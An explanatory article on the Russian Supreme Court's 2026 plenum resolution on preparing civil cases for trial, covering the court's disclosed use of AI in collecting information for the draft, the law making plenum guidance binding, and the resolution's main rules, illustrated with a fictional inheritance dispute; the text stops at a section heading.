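# The Russian Supreme Court's first use of AI in drafting a plenum resolution

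## What is a plenum resolution, and why do civil cases need preparing?

On 21 May 2026 Russia's Supreme Court adopted Resolution No. 15, its new guidance to judges on preparing civil cases for trial. V. V. Gorshkov, the judge who presented the draft a month earlier, said that AI had helped with it, a first for a document of this kind. According to the court's monthly bulletin, Верховный Суд РФ's *Пленум Верховного Суда Российской Федерации* (2026), the drafters used AI, among other means, to collect and process information.

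A plenum resolution is a document in which the Plenum, the assembly of all the Supreme Court's judges, explains how courts should apply some part of the law, without deciding any particular case. A mistake in a resolution goes out to every court at once, so it can do more harm than a bad judgment, which hurts the people in one case and can usually be appealed. Russian courts decided more than 34 million cases of all kinds in 2025, according to Chief Justice Igor Krasnov in Верховный Суд РФ's *Доклад Председателя Верховного Суда на итоговом совещании за 2025 год* (2026). Resolution No. 15 concerns only the civil ones.

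### The court and its Plenum

The Supreme Court heads two systems of courts. The courts of general jurisdiction try criminal cases and ordinary civil disputes, such as those over wages or a flat. The arbitration courts try economic disputes, mostly between businesses. Despite their English name, they are state courts, not private arbitration bodies. Until 2014 they had their own top court, the Supreme Arbitration Court, and some of its guidance is still in force. A separate Constitutional Court rules on whether laws comply with the Constitution.

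The 2014 law on the Supreme Court, in the English text from the Supreme Court of the Russian Federation (2014), sets the number of its judges at 170. The Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, appoints them on the President's proposal. All of them belong to the Plenum. The Chief Justice can invite outsiders to its sessions, and the April session on the civil cases draft had plenty: a deputy prosecutor general, a deputy justice minister, and representatives of the President, the government and both houses of parliament. Only the judges vote. (The Plenum is easy to confuse with the Presidium, a body of eleven of the same judges, which re-examines individual judgments and approves published reviews of court practice.)

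Article 126 of the Constitution gives the Supreme Court the power to issue guidance, and the 2014 law sets out the details. Under Article 2 of that law, the court gives "clarifications on issues of judicial practice, based on its study and generalization", so that courts everywhere apply the law in the same way. Article 5 assigns this task to the Plenum. The judges may explain statutes but not write them, and they are supposed to base their explanations on what lower courts do. To have a statute changed, they must send parliament a bill, like anyone else with the right to propose laws.

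### How a resolution gets written

Under the court's rules of procedure, Верховный Суд РФ's *Об утверждении Регламента Верховного Суда Российской Федерации* (2014), as of March 2026, the Chief Justice plans the Plenum's work, draws up the agenda and puts the questions to the judges. The Plenum must meet at least once every four months. Its subjects for the first half of 2026 included preparing civil cases. The subject made sense because the existing guidance, Resolution No. 11, dated from 2008, and Gorshkov counted about 500 amendments to the Civil Procedure Code since then. The Plenum had also already issued new resolutions in 2024 on preparing arbitration court cases and administrative cases.

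Next, the court has to find out how lower courts have been deciding cases. Under the rules, the Chief Justice's deputies organise summaries of practice, the court's chambers compile them, and individual judges directly examine lower courts' practice. For Resolution No. 15, the drafters analysed judgments and scholarly works, and the bulletin's only remark about AI is in the sentence describing that analysis.

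The rules presuppose that a draft has developers and allow the judges and the Plenum's secretary (a judge whom the Plenum elects for three years) to take part, but they do not specify who writes it. In this case, the Judicial Chamber for Civil Cases and the court's department for analysing judicial practice were responsible for writing the draft. They were joined by a working group that included Supreme Court judges, legal academics and officials from the Prosecutor General's Office and the Justice Ministry.

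The court then sent the draft for comment to courts of general jurisdiction, the President's legal directorate, universities and research institutes. The Scientific-Consultative Council, an advisory body attached to the court, also discussed it. The rules of procedure don't require this consultation, though the council has its own regulation. According to the bulletin, many of the comments were included in the text.

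At the Plenum, a judge presents the draft and others comment on it. On 21 April, a judge of the Moscow Regional Court and a researcher from the government's institute of legislation spoke after Gorshkov. The drafters still had work to do on paragraphs 9, 18 and 36. The Plenum can, if necessary, form an editorial commission for such revisions, which considers comments made at the session or sent in writing.

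The plenum then votes on the resolution. At least two thirds of the serving judges must attend, and a majority of those taking part must vote in favor. If all 170 seats are filled, at least 114 judges must attend, and 58 votes could be enough to pass the resolution. After the vote, the secretary and the drafters make a final editorial check, and the secretary and the Chief Justice sign the text. The court then publishes it on its website and in its bulletin.

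Many people read the document, most of them experienced lawyers. But the rules contain no provision on AI at any of these stages, so any checking of the AI's output happened through the ordinary routine or through arrangements the drafters made themselves.

### Does a judge have to follow it?

Russia has a civil law system, in which parliament sets out the law in codes and courts do not make it by precedent as American courts do. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Supreme Court to Launch First Comprehensive Review of AI Legal Cases* draws this contrast, but also describes the Supreme Court's reviews of practice as a way to issue "binding instructions" to lower courts. It is odd that a court that does not make law by precedent can bind lower courts this way, and plenum resolutions raise the same puzzle.

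On 21 May 2026, the day it adopted Resolution No. 15, the Supreme Court's Plenum sent parliament a bill to put the word "guiding" before "clarifications" in the 2014 law (Верховный Суд РФ, *О внесении в Государственную Думу Федерального Собрания Российской Федерации проекта федерального конституционного*, 2026). The judges' explanatory note starts from Article 120 of the Constitution, under which judges are independent and subject only to the Constitution and federal law. A plenum resolution is not part of either. The judges admit in the note that no law then in force called their clarifications guiding, but say that courts in their daily work do not doubt that the clarifications are binding.

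Judges have reason to follow the Plenum because their judgments can be overturned on appeal. The note lists articles in three procedural codes that let higher courts overturn a judgment based on a misreading of the law, and the judges count a reading that departs from the Plenum's as a misreading. The judge in Omsk could therefore adopt a different reading without breaking any statute, but the judgment would probably not survive. Judges can be slow to adjust. *В России повышают статус разъяснений пленума Верховного суда* (2026), an article in the government newspaper Российская газета, describes judges who kept to their old approach after a perfectly clear explanation from the Plenum, until the Supreme Court had reversed several judgments.

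Parliament passed the bill in July. President Putin signed it on 4 August, as Парламентская газета's *Путин подписал закон о руководящем характере разъяснений пленума Верховного суда* (2026) reported, and it took effect on 4 September. Besides adding the new word, the law lets the Plenum call in the presidents of lower courts to report on how their courts apply its resolutions. Российская газета's *СФ одобрил право пленума Верховного суда заслушивать доклады нижестоящих судов* (2026) lists who must come: the heads of the appeal and cassation courts, the regional courts, the arbitration courts and the Intellectual Property Court. (Cassation is the second level of appeal, on points of law.) District courts are not on the list, so presumably the regional court above them reports for them.

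Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. The law firm Lidings' *From September 4, 2026, the Law on the Guiding Nature of the* (2026) treats the word "guiding" as a formality, since courts already regarded the clarifications as binding in practice. The firm leaves open whether the reports will stay statistical or turn into administrative control over how judges decide. Vladimir Gruzdev, who chairs the Association of Lawyers of Russia, welcomed the law in Российская газета, calling the Presidium's positions binding but saying of the Plenum's clarifications only that they help keep the reading of the law uniform. Торочешникова (2026), introducing a discussion on Radio Svoboda, argued that a stronger Plenum and Presidium would shrink the already small room that Russian judges have for discretion and independence.

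The critics have a point about the reports in particular. Under the court's rules, the Chief Justice, who chairs the Plenum, recommends candidates to the Russian President to head most of these courts, and can ask the judges' qualification board to suspend or end the powers of their sitting heads. A court head reporting to the Plenum is therefore unlikely to see the report as only a way to share statistics.

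A further bill would give the guidance more weight on appeal. The State Duma, the lower house, passed it at first reading on 24 November 2026, according to РАПСИ's *ГД приняла в первом чтении проект ВС РФ о рассмотрении части жалоб* (2026). It would amend the codes so that misinterpreting the law includes deciding a case without taking account of a position in a plenum resolution. Higher courts could then treat such a judgment as wrong. The judge in Omsk could apparently still take account of the Plenum's position and explain why it does not fit the case, though appeal courts might not accept that. A plenum resolution already works like law for most purposes, and the dispute is about how far a judge with a good reason can depart from one.

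Someone who lost a case under the Plenum's previous guidance can sometimes have it reopened when that guidance changes. In the note to the "guiding" bill, the judges cite Article 392 of the Civil Procedure Code, which deals with reopening judgments that have already taken effect, among the ways to undo a reading that departs from the Plenum's. But the court does not appear to treat every new explanation as grounds for reopening old cases. It can explicitly permit review when it wants to, as the Presidium did on 1 July 2026 in Верховный Суд РФ's *Об утверждении Обзора судебной практики Верховного Суда Российской Федерации № 2 (2026)* (2026). There it allowed the review of final judgments in similar cases that rest on a different reading from the one in point 21 of its practice review. The final provisions of Resolution No. 15 repeal Resolution No. 11 and contain no such permission.

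### What preparation is for

Case preparation is the stage between a court's acceptance of a civil claim and the trial. The Supreme Court of the Russian Federation's *On Preparing Civil Cases for Court Trial* (2026), the English text of Resolution No. 15, states that preparation is compulsory for practically every civil case, however simple. The main exception is the court order, a simplified decision that a judge issues on an undisputed claim without a hearing, so there is no trial to prepare for.

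If one heir sues another over a flat, the judge has to work out before the trial which facts matter (including ones that neither side has raised), which law applies, who else should take part, and what evidence each side must bring. The judge also has to try to reconcile the two. If the judge skips this and a third heir turns up after the judgment, the court has ruled on the rights of someone who never had a say, and a higher court must cancel the decision whatever its merits. Smaller failures, such as a missing document or an absent witness, mean another hearing, and the ordinary limit for deciding a civil case is two months. Gorshkov told the Plenum that proper preparation lets a court finish most cases in a single hearing. That is plausible, but the bulletin's account includes no figures to support it.

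### Some terms from AI

The AI that people now use to search and summarise documents is usually a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to a request. Its best-known fault is hallucination, which means presenting something false as fact, such as a court ruling that does not exist. This is a serious risk for lawyers, because an invented ruling can look just like a real one until somebody tries to find it.

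One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. The model first fetches documents from a chosen collection, such as a database of judgments, and then bases its answer on them. This makes invented rulings less likely and gives readers documents to check the answer against, but the model can still fetch the wrong judgment or misreport what a judgment says.

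## What did AI do in drafting the new resolution?

AI helped the drafters of Resolution No. 15 collect and process information. The court's own account is half a sentence in its July 2026 bulletin, Верховный Суд РФ (2026), and gives no other details. The claim that AI produced a version of the text comes from a secondhand report in English.

### The April session

Judge Vyacheslav Gorshkov presented the draft when the Plenum discussed it on 21 April 2026, with Chief Justice Krasnov in the chair. One sentence in the bulletin's summary of his speech mentions both the analysis and summarising of court practice and scholarly works and the use of AI, among other means, to collect and process information. The Russian sentence doesn't specify who did this work, so the judges of the civil chamber, the staff of the department that analyses court practice, or an academic in the working group could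 have used the AI.

(The Plenum had other business that day. It also approved a Moscow bill on the number of justices of the peace, the judges who handle minor cases, in Верховный Суд РФ's *О проекте федерального закона «О внесении изменения в статью 1 Федерального закона»* (2026). That decision happens to be No. 11 of 2026 and has nothing to do with the Resolution No. 11 that the civil cases draft was to replace.)

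The English report, Scottish Legal News' *And finally... Russian roulette*, attributes the story to "pro-Kremlin media" without naming an outlet. It quotes Gorshkov as saying that AI served "for the collection and processing of information", which matches the bulletin. The report's other wording is less reliable. It says the court had used AI to assist in drafting and mentions a version "generated with the help of AI". Someone who read only this would probably picture a chatbot writing a first version and the judges editing it. That may have happened, but the Russian sentence doesn't support nearly that much, and a loose translation would explain the English wording just as well.

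### From the draft to the adopted text

Gorshkov presented the draft on 21 April, so whatever AI did for that draft, it did before then. The session ended with three paragraphs marked for clarification, and the Plenum adopted the final text on 21 May.

Scottish Legal News reported that the AI-assisted draft was circulated for further editing before the Plenum adopted it. The Plenum often discusses a draft at one session and approves it at a later one, after revisions. At another session under Krasnov, according to a Supreme Court news item, the judges discussed a new draft on creditors' claims in bankruptcy and approved amendments to more than two dozen older resolutions after considering comments from the previous session. The month of editing therefore doesn't show whether the AI's work was good or bad.

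The choice of paragraphs doesn't help much to show what AI did either. If the numbering stayed the same, paragraph 9 is about working out which law applies to a dispute, and paragraph 18 is about checking that the case is in the right court and that the same parties have no other case running. Both are full of references to articles of the codes, which lawyers would check twice anyway. The bulletin doesn't explain the extra work or link it to AI. Even a line-by-line comparison of the April draft with the May text would only show what people changed during that month, not which parts of the April draft AI contributed to.

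The adopted resolution does not mention that AI was used in drafting it. In the Supreme Court of the Russian Federation's English translation, the preamble gives the resolution's purpose, "the correct and uniform application by courts" of the rules on preparation, and the legal basis for the Plenum's power to explain those rules. The body mentions AI only in a rule for litigants. The acknowledgement of AI's role is in the bulletin, so a district judge who looked up only the resolution would not learn of it. It would be unfair to call this concealment, since the preamble also leaves out the working group, the universities and everyone else who helped.

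### What the court has disclosed

| Question | What the bulletin contains |
|---|---|
| Who prepared the draft? | The civil chamber and the department for analysing practice, with a working group |
| What was the AI for? | Collecting and processing information |
| Was AI the only means? | No, it was one of several |
| Who operated it? | Nothing |
| Which model was it, and who supplied it? | Nothing |
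| Which documents did it work on? | No list, only a mention of court practice and scholarly works in the same sentence |
| Who checked its output, and how? | Nothing |
| Did any of the wording come from it? | Nothing |

In *Правосудие в один клик*, an article for the legal information company Garant, Екатерина Некрасова recalls that the Supreme Court had reported a few months earlier that Russian courts were testing four language models. The model used for the draft could be one of them.

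The AI could also be an ordinary commercial product. Russia's two main legal databases both have AI assistants, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Russia* (2026), a survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system. ConsultantPlus launched its assistant in December 2025, four months before the April session. It answers lawyers' questions and provides relevant documents from the company's database. Garant's assistant, ISKRA, can analyse case law and produce templates for legal documents. Either would fit Gorshkov's phrase well. A general chatbot with no legal database behind it would fit too, but it would be a worse choice because the drafters would have had no ready set of documents to check its answers against. Nothing in the bulletin makes one of these more likely than the others.

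A little more is known about the documents, because Gorshkov described what the draft had to cover. The drafters were building on the 2008 guidance and took account of the two related resolutions from 2024. Since 2008 the Plenum had also addressed parts of the subject in resolutions on other procedural questions, and the drafters wanted to put the general points in order. They also wanted to write down approaches that courts had developed in practice and that no Supreme Court guidance had yet covered.

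AI would have been most useful for that last task. A clerk can collect the old resolutions and the amendments to the Civil Procedure Code by hand, because it's clear what they are and where to find them. But there is no list of the approaches that district courts have worked out for themselves, so finding them means searching a very large number of judgments without knowing exactly what to look for. This part of the work would also be hard for outsiders to check. The resolution's general provisions cite articles of the codes but not the judgments the drafters studied, so a reader can't tell whether a given approach was common in Russian courts or came from a handful of rulings that the tool happened to return.

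The only checks on record are the ones that any draft goes through: comments from courts and universities, review by the advisory council, and the debate. Those readers saw a finished draft and presumably never saw what the AI had returned. If so, they could catch a bad rule but would have had trouble noticing that a relevant line of cases was missing.

### Three ways to read the phrase

"Processing" is a roomy word, in Russian as in English. What follows is inference from the wording, since the court has not explained it.

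For example, paragraph 18 requires a judge preparing a case to check whether an arbitration court has a bankruptcy case open against either party. Suppose the drafters wanted to know whether district judges were doing this.

The most modest possibility is that AI only found and sorted rulings. The tool would search a database, return, say, 400 judgments in which a party's bankruptcy mattered, and sort them by whether the judge had checked for it. People would then read the judgments and draw the conclusions. Evidence for this reading could be a search log, a list of the judgments returned, or a statement of which database the tool searched and how many rulings it found.

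AI may also have summarised what it found. The drafters would then have received a page stating that most courts check for bankruptcy at the start, that some do so only when a party raises it, and that appeal courts have overturned a number of the resulting judgments. They might have read a few of the 400 rulings, or none. Evidence for this would be summaries in the drafting file with references to the judgments they were based on. The court's chambers already compile summaries of practice routinely, so one could ask whether a person or AI wrote the first draft of those for Resolution No. 15.

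AI may instead have proposed text, such as a sentence on the judge's duty to check, which the drafters then kept, changed or discarded. Saved drafts would show whether this happened if they could be matched with the tool's output, as would a plain statement from one of the drafters. The style of the adopted text can't show it, because so many people edited the text. In the Russian original, paragraphs 4 and 9 each have an unclosed bracket, which looks more like a human mistake than a machine's but doesn't prove who wrote the rest.

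The first reading is almost certainly right, since it is roughly what "collection" means. The second is likely, because summarising is one of the most common uses of language models, and anyone who searched with one would probably also use the summary it produced. The main reason for doubt is that the Russian sentence lists the analysis and summarising of practice first, as a separate item, and mentions AI only with the collecting and processing. This could mean that people did the summarising. The only support for the third reading is a phrase in Scottish Legal News about a version generated with AI's help, which is weak evidence.

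The draft resolution went out for comment, and AI may also have helped sort the replies, which would count as processing information. The sentence in the bulletin points more towards case law and scholarship, but it doesn't rule this out.

### Was it really the first time?

The claim that this was a first should be qualified. The bulletin's summary of the speech does not use the words "for the first time", and neither does Scottish Legal News, which described the event as "not without precedent".

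Russian courts were already using AI. In May 2025, Viktor Momotov, then chair of the Council of Judges, the judiciary's self-governing body, said about 35 per cent of courts used it. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice also cites reports that the Vologda Regional Court uses AI to draft judicial decisions, which goes well beyond collecting information.

The claim that this was the first use of AI in drafting a plenum resolution is plausible, and neither account mentions an earlier case. But the court's rules of procedure don't require anyone to report using AI on a draft. A clerk could have asked a chatbot to summarise some judgments for one of the 2024 resolutions, and nobody outside the court would know. It is safer to say that Resolution No. 15 is the first plenum resolution for which the court is known to have acknowledged using AI.

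### What the court's judges have said since

Half a year later, Denis Kunev, a Supreme Court judge who heads the court's centre for AI, described a plan to use AI to inform the court's guidance. He spoke at Kazan Digital Week, a technology forum, and РАПСИ reported the speech on 29 October 2026. Kunev wants AI to summarise court practice, identify recurring mistakes, and group the reasons why higher courts cancel or change decisions. The Supreme Court could then see early which questions need its guidance, and the results would in effect set the subjects of future practice reviews and training courses for judges.

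This would give AI an earlier role than the one Gorshkov described. The drafters of Resolution No. 15 already had their subject from the court's plan of work, whereas under Kunev's plan AI would help find the subject. If it turned out, for example, that appeal courts in many regions kept cancelling judgments because a judge had left out someone whose rights were at stake, the court would have a reason to issue guidance on that. Kunev added that the aim was to follow trends, and that the court should not rate an individual judge by a single indicator.

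Kunev also said that when AI drafts all or part of a judgment, the judge must check every fact against the case file and make sure that every legal reference is genuine and applicable. In РАПСИ's report, these conditions apply to decisions in individual cases, and there is no similar rule for AI that helps write guidance. This is odd, because the court had already used AI for that.

Judging by the speech, a proper check would establish that the documents the AI cites exist, that it reports their content correctly, and that they bear on the question. The court's services are to run on a closed network, send no data to public clouds, and record every exchange between a user and the system. It is not known whether the drafters of Resolution No. 15 worked under similar conditions. If they kept such a record, it would fill in most of the empty rows in the table above.

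To limit hallucinations, Kunev wants the AI to rely on official sources, meaning verified Supreme Court decisions that have taken effect. This suits a judge who needs to know the court's position, but it limits the search for new subjects. Most cases never reach the Supreme Court, so its decisions give only a partial picture of what goes wrong in district courts. To group the reasons for reversals across the country, the AI would also have to read the judgments of the regional, appeal and cassation courts, and the Supreme Court would need another way to ensure that the AI reads them correctly.

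Krasnov has also described pilot projects in which judges can use AI to check their judgments against the Supreme Court's legal positions, Российская газета reported in October. РАПСИ reported on 1 December that representatives of the court had demonstrated AI systems for court proceedings at AI Journey, an annual international conference.

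## What does the resolution require of judges, and what changed after 18 years?

Resolution No. 15 has 68 paragraphs, which cover a civil case from the court's acceptance of the claim to the trial date. Most explain rules already in the Civil Procedure Code. In some places the Plenum goes beyond those rules, mainly where the Code has a gap.

The rules are easier to follow in a single case. Suppose a man named Pavel dies in Tver and leaves his flat by will to his son Boris, his daughter Vera and his grandson Gleb, who is 15. His other daughter, Anna, gets nothing. She thinks her father had dementia and didn't understand what he was signing, so she asks the district court to annul the will. Boris is the one living in the flat, and she sues only him. (Anna and her family are fictional.)

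### The five tasks

Article 148 of the Code sets out five tasks of preparation (facts, applicable law, participants, evidence and reconciliation), and under paragraph 7 all of them are compulsory.

The relevant facts are those on which the claim and the objections depend. In Anna's case they include whether Pavel understood his actions on the day he signed, who else inherits, and possibly when Anna found out about the will. Even if Anna has written three pages about how badly Boris treated their father and nothing about Pavel's health that week, paragraph 8 requires the judge to identify the missing facts and tell each side which ones it must prove.

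Similarly, if Anna cites the wrong article of the Civil Code, the judge applies the right one. But the judge can't normally give her more than she asked for. Paragraph 9 allows that only where a statute does, for example when a court undoes the effects of a void transaction to protect public interests.

The judge has to work out the applicable law during preparation but doesn't have to name it in the ruling that opens preparation (paragraph 14). This leaves the judge free to reconsider after Boris replies. But if Anna has no lawyer, she could spend weeks arguing under the wrong article. The judge's explanation of what she has to prove is a strong hint about which law applies, but she may not recognize it.

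### The ruling on preparation

Preparation starts only after the court has accepted the claim. If the judge requested Pavel's medical records before then, they would have no legal force as evidence and the decision could not rest on them (paragraph 13). A single judge then issues a ruling on preparation, either separately or in the same document that accepts the claim.

The ruling sets out what each participant has to do, how and by when, and determines who is taking part. It must also state that the parties can ask the court, a mediator or a judicial conciliator for help settling the dispute. Everyone in the case gets a copy. If something else comes up, such as a request from Boris for more documents, the judge can issue a further ruling.

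The judge also checks for other cases between the same people. If Boris has a claim against Anna in the same court, the judge considers joining the two cases or suspending one. If a court has already decided the same claim between them on the same grounds, and that decision is in force, the judge ends Anna's case (paragraph 18).

Paragraph 20 also requires judges to explain interim measures, which a court can order at any stage to make sure its decision can take effect. Anna might ask for a ban on selling the flat during the case. A lawyer would think of this at the start, so the explanation mostly helps people who don't have one.

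### Interviewing the parties

The judge may interview Anna to find out exactly what she wants, what facts and evidence she relies on, and what objections she expects. The judge may also interview Boris to ask for his objections, suggest that he bring evidence for them, and, where necessary, explain his right to file a counterclaim.

Interviews are optional, and under paragraph 22 the judge should consider whether coming to court would be difficult or expensive for a party and whether it would slow the case down. The judge can interview the parties together or separately, more than once if necessary, and can do so by web conference. If Boris doesn't turn up, the judge can interview Anna alone. The court makes an audio recording, a written record or both (paragraph 23), because a party might otherwise deny having conceded something in the interview.

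The interview is also a good time to discuss settling. The Plenum calls reconciliation the preferred way to end a civil dispute, and paragraph 24 sets out what the judge must explain to the parties. If they settle and the court approves the agreement, the case ends and neither can bring the same claim again. The state can enforce the agreement against a party who breaks it, and Anna gets part of her court fee back. While explaining this, the judge may not predict who will win or comment on the evidence, which is hard because most people want to know their chances before they settle.

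If Anna and Boris agree to try conciliation, the judge issues a ruling that defines the questions they will try to settle, sets a deadline, and approves the judicial conciliator they have chosen. But a deal between the two would not be enough, because Vera and Gleb have rights to the same flat and a court can't approve a settlement that violates other people's rights.

### The heirs whom nobody sued

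Normally a plaintiff chooses whom to sue, and the court decides the case only against those defendants. Paragraph 29 repeats this rule and allows a judge to add a defendant without being asked only when the nature of the dispute makes it impossible to hear the case without that person. The Plenum's first example, a claim to annul a will brought against one of several heirs, matches Anna's situation exactly. Her claim can't be heard against Boris alone because a court can't annul the will for him and leave it in force for Vera and Gleb.

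So the judge adds them both. The ruling has to explain why the case can't go ahead without them, and they receive it with copies of the claim and its attachments. Because Gleb is 15, the judge has to involve him personally, along with his representative (paragraph 34). If nobody knows where Vera lives, the judge appoints a representative for her and sends the ruling to the local bar association (paragraph 35).

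After adding the heirs Anna left out, the judge prepares the case again. Anna could have avoided this delay by naming all three at the start. In paragraph 4 the Plenum distinguishes events that require new preparation, such as adding a defendant, from smaller ones, such as a counterclaim, after which the judge only adds what is missing from the earlier preparation.

The judge has less power over other people who might have an interest in the flat:

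| Who turns up | What the judge can do |
|---|---|
| Another daughter who also gets nothing under the will | Must tell her about the case and bring her in as a co-plaintiff if she agrees. If she refuses, may add her as a third party on Anna's side (paragraph 28) |
| A friend who claims the flat for himself under a later will | Must tell him he can join, but may not bring him in. He has to file his own claim (paragraph 31) |
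| A buyer to whom Boris has already sold his share | May add the buyer as a third party, since the decision could affect the buyer's rights against Boris (paragraph 32) |

If Anna had instead sued the wrong person, such as a neighbour who inherits nothing, the judge could suggest replacing the neighbour with the heirs, but Anna would have to agree. If she refused, the case would go ahead against the neighbour (paragraph 30), and she would presumably lose. Some plaintiffs sue an irrelevant person in a convenient town to get the case heard there. The Plenum requires the judge to send such a case to the court that would have heard it if the plaintiff had sued the right defendant.

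Leaving out an heir can undo the whole judgment, so judges have good reason to be generous about whom they add to a case. But under paragraph 67, nobody can appeal separately against a ruling that adds or refuses to add a third party that has no claim of its own. If the judge refused to add the buyer of Boris's share, the buyer would have to wait until after the decision on the will to challenge the refusal.

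### Evidence and advance disclosure

Each side has to prove the facts it relies on. Anna needs evidence of her father's condition, and Boris may want witnesses who remember the father as lucid. The judge has to warn them both that if one holds back evidence, the court may accept the other's account.

Under paragraph 41, the ruling on preparation gives the defendant a deadline for submitting evidence. The deadline can be no later than the preliminary hearing or, if there isn't one, the trial. If the defendant misses it, the court may decide the case on the evidence it already has. The defendant can ask for more time, and the judge decides whether to give it.

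The parties also have to disclose their evidence to each other in advance. When Anna files a letter from her father's doctor, she must include proof that she sent it to the other participants early enough for them to study it before the hearing. The Supreme Court's English text uses the phrase "timely disclosure", which is a little weak, because the Russian word means "in advance". The rule is meant to stop Boris from first producing his evidence on the morning of the hearing.

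Before the Plenum's resolution, lawyers had already debated how presenting evidence to the court relates to disclosing it to the other side. In *Установление обстоятельств гражданских дел*, Михайлов and Олегов (2021) found the two closely connected but criticised courts that sometimes treated them as the same. They also examined the deadline for disclosure. Paragraph 41 treats them as separate acts but requires a party presenting evidence to prove that it has disclosed it. The paragraph gives no number of days, so courts will interpret "early enough" differently.

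The rule is also fairly lenient. If a litigant files documents without sending copies to the other participants, the court lets them read the documents and can, if someone asks, tell the litigant to send copies (paragraph 46). That paragraph does not allow the judge to reject the documents. A litigant who sends no copies therefore mostly risks being told to send them later, unless the judge treats the behaviour as deliberate delay.

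Some evidence is out of the parties' reach. A clinic might refuse to give Anna her father's records, and she can then ask the court to request them. She has to explain and confirm that she couldn't get them herself, or the judge may refuse (paragraph 43). If a former nurse of Pavel's now lives in Vladivostok and can't come to Tver, the judge can ask a court there to question her. (The English text calls such a request a "court order", the same term it uses for the simplified decision on an undisputed claim.)

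The central question, whether Pavel understood what he was signing, probably needs a psychiatrist's opinion based on the records. If neither side asks for an expert examination, the judge can raise the matter and even order one (paragraph 49). The judge must do this at a preliminary hearing. The judge may suspend the case while the experts work, and must resume preparation once their report arrives.

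Paragraph 42 covers what counts as evidence, including the duty to tell the court about facts obtained with AI.

### What a judge can look up

Russian civil courts rely mostly on evidence the parties submit. Under paragraph 44, a court requests evidence on its own initiative in cases set by law, such as adoption. Paragraph 45 gives judges much more discretion.

If the parties haven't supplied information that the case needs, the judge may get it directly from a database that holds it. The Plenum's examples include the state registers of real estate and of companies, the postal tracking service, and the courts' own information systems. In Anna's case, the judge could look in the real estate register to see whether Boris had already sold his share, or check whether Vera's copy of the claim had reached her. The judge must tell the parties about the information and put it in the case file, and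 they can dispute its reliability.

This helps people who don't know which extract to order, or can't afford a lawyer who does. It could also keep the court from having to postpone a hearing over one missing page. One objection is that the judge starts helping one side. If Boris's best argument is that Anna hasn't proved something, and the judge then finds the proof in a register, Boris could reasonably feel that he is arguing against the court as well. The paragraph covers only information that the case needs and the parties failed to supply, and the judge can't keep the search secret.

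The paragraph also covers closed sources, which are much harder to check than an entry in the real estate register. One of its examples is the Bank of Russia's Know Your Client platform, which rates businesses by the risk that they are involved in suspicious transactions. A company can dispute a bad rating in court, but it would do so without seeing everything behind the rating.

### The preliminary hearing and a late claim

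Under paragraph 53, it is mostly up to the judge whether to hold a preliminary hearing before the trial. Paragraph 54 lists situations in which one is compulsory. The judge must hold one to suspend or end a case, to send it to another court, or to leave the claim "without consideration", which means closing the case without deciding who is right. The judge must also hold one when deciding temporarily where a child will live, when one person sues on behalf of many (a group claim), and when the defendant objects that the plaintiff sued too late.

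Boris raises that last objection. Suppose Anna had one year to file her claim from 10 March 2025, the day she learned of the will, and she filed on 1 June 2026, almost three months late. She answers that she was in hospital for most of the spring and asks the court to restore the missed time limit.

The judge can now examine evidence, but only as much as this question requires (paragraph 56). When did Anna really learn of the will? How long was she in hospital, and could she have sent someone else to file the claim? The judge has to look at all the circumstances that kept her from suing in time, and can ask both sides for evidence on the point. (The English text breaks off in the middle of this paragraph's example about time limits, so a reader who needs the detail should use the Russian one.)

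If Anna had no good reason for being late, the judge dismisses the claim at the preliminary hearing without examining the other facts, including whether Pavel understood his will. Anna can appeal. If the judge finds no grounds to conclude that she was late without good reason, the case goes on towards trial, where Boris can raise the objection again (paragraph 60).

Dealing with the time limit first saves work when the claim is too late, because the family avoids paying for a psychiatric report that couldn't change the outcome. This is harsh on a plaintiff who misunderstood the deadline but otherwise has a strong case, though the harshness comes mostly from the Code. The Plenum adds an instruction to consider all the reasons for the delay together, which should help Anna a little.

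As a general rule, the judge can't decide the substance of the dispute at the preliminary hearing. The Plenum applies this rule strictly when a defendant admits the claim. If Anna drops her claim, the judge can end the case at the preliminary hearing, provided that this breaks no law and harms nobody else's rights. But if Boris admits the claim, the judge has to wait for the trial before accepting the admission and ruling for Anna. The wait makes sense in a case with several heirs, since Boris might be happy to give up the flat while Vera is not. Its purpose is less clear when there is only one defendant and everybody agrees.

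### How long preparation can take

The preliminary hearing must fit within the ordinary two-month limit. But in a complex case, the judge may set a longer period for it after letting the parties comment. The judge must then issue a written ruling that gives the reasons and the specific period.

Paragraph 58 explains how to count the time. The extra period comes on top of the limit in the Code:

2 months + 3 months = 5 months

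If Anna's claim reached the court on 1 June and the judge set three months for the preliminary hearing, a decision by 1 November would still be on time. Without that ruling, the deadline would be 1 August.

The judge in Tver could probably justify this. The Plenum says a case can be complex because it has many participants, because people live far away, or because the court needs to collect a lot of evidence or wait for answers to its requests. Vera could live in Vladivostok, and the medical records may be spread over several clinics. The list is not exhaustive, so judges can use other reasons.

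Judges may use the extra time to prepare cases better, or only to stay within the limit on paper. *Трансформация подготовки дела к судебному разбирательству* (2025), an article published a year before the resolution, identifies each judge's caseload and the duty to meet statutory deadlines as the two main pressures on preparation. According to the article, these pressures have changed what preparation consists of. Paragraph 58 eases the deadline pressure but does nothing about caseloads, so a judge with too many cases will still have too little time for interviews, however many months each case may take.

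Litigants have little control over this decision. They can tell the judge they don't want a longer wait, but they usually can't separately appeal a ruling that only delays the case. Their main protection is that the judge must give reasons and name a period, along with the general rule that the whole case must take a reasonable time.

When a plaintiff has sued the wrong person and the court replaces that defendant, the time limit restarts on the day of the ruling (paragraph 30). The paragraph on added defendants, such as Vera and Gleb, has no such provision, although the preparation must be repeated. A cautious judge would set an extended period by a reasoned ruling rather than assume that the time limit had restarted.

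### Penalties for delay

Boris lives in the flat, so he benefits from delay. He might ask for an adjournment, then for documents he doesn't need, then for another adjournment. Paragraph 20 gives the judge several ways to respond.

The judge first has to explain that everyone must use their procedural rights in good faith. If Boris still obstructs the case, the court can make him pay the court costs or refuse to treat his own expenses as necessary, so he can't recover them from Anna. If he does so systematically, it can also order him to compensate her for the time she actually lost. The judge may raise clear signs of bad faith at the preliminary hearing even if Anna hasn't complained.

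These penalties are all financial, and the resolution sets no amounts. Whether they work depends on how much Boris gains by waiting. If he is living in a large flat rent-free, having to compensate Anna for her lost time may not worry him. The rule also poses some risk to honest litigants, because a person without a lawyer may file a series of useless requests out of confusion. The Plenum's example covers only repeated requests whose sole purpose is delay, which should protect such a person.

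### Going straight to trial

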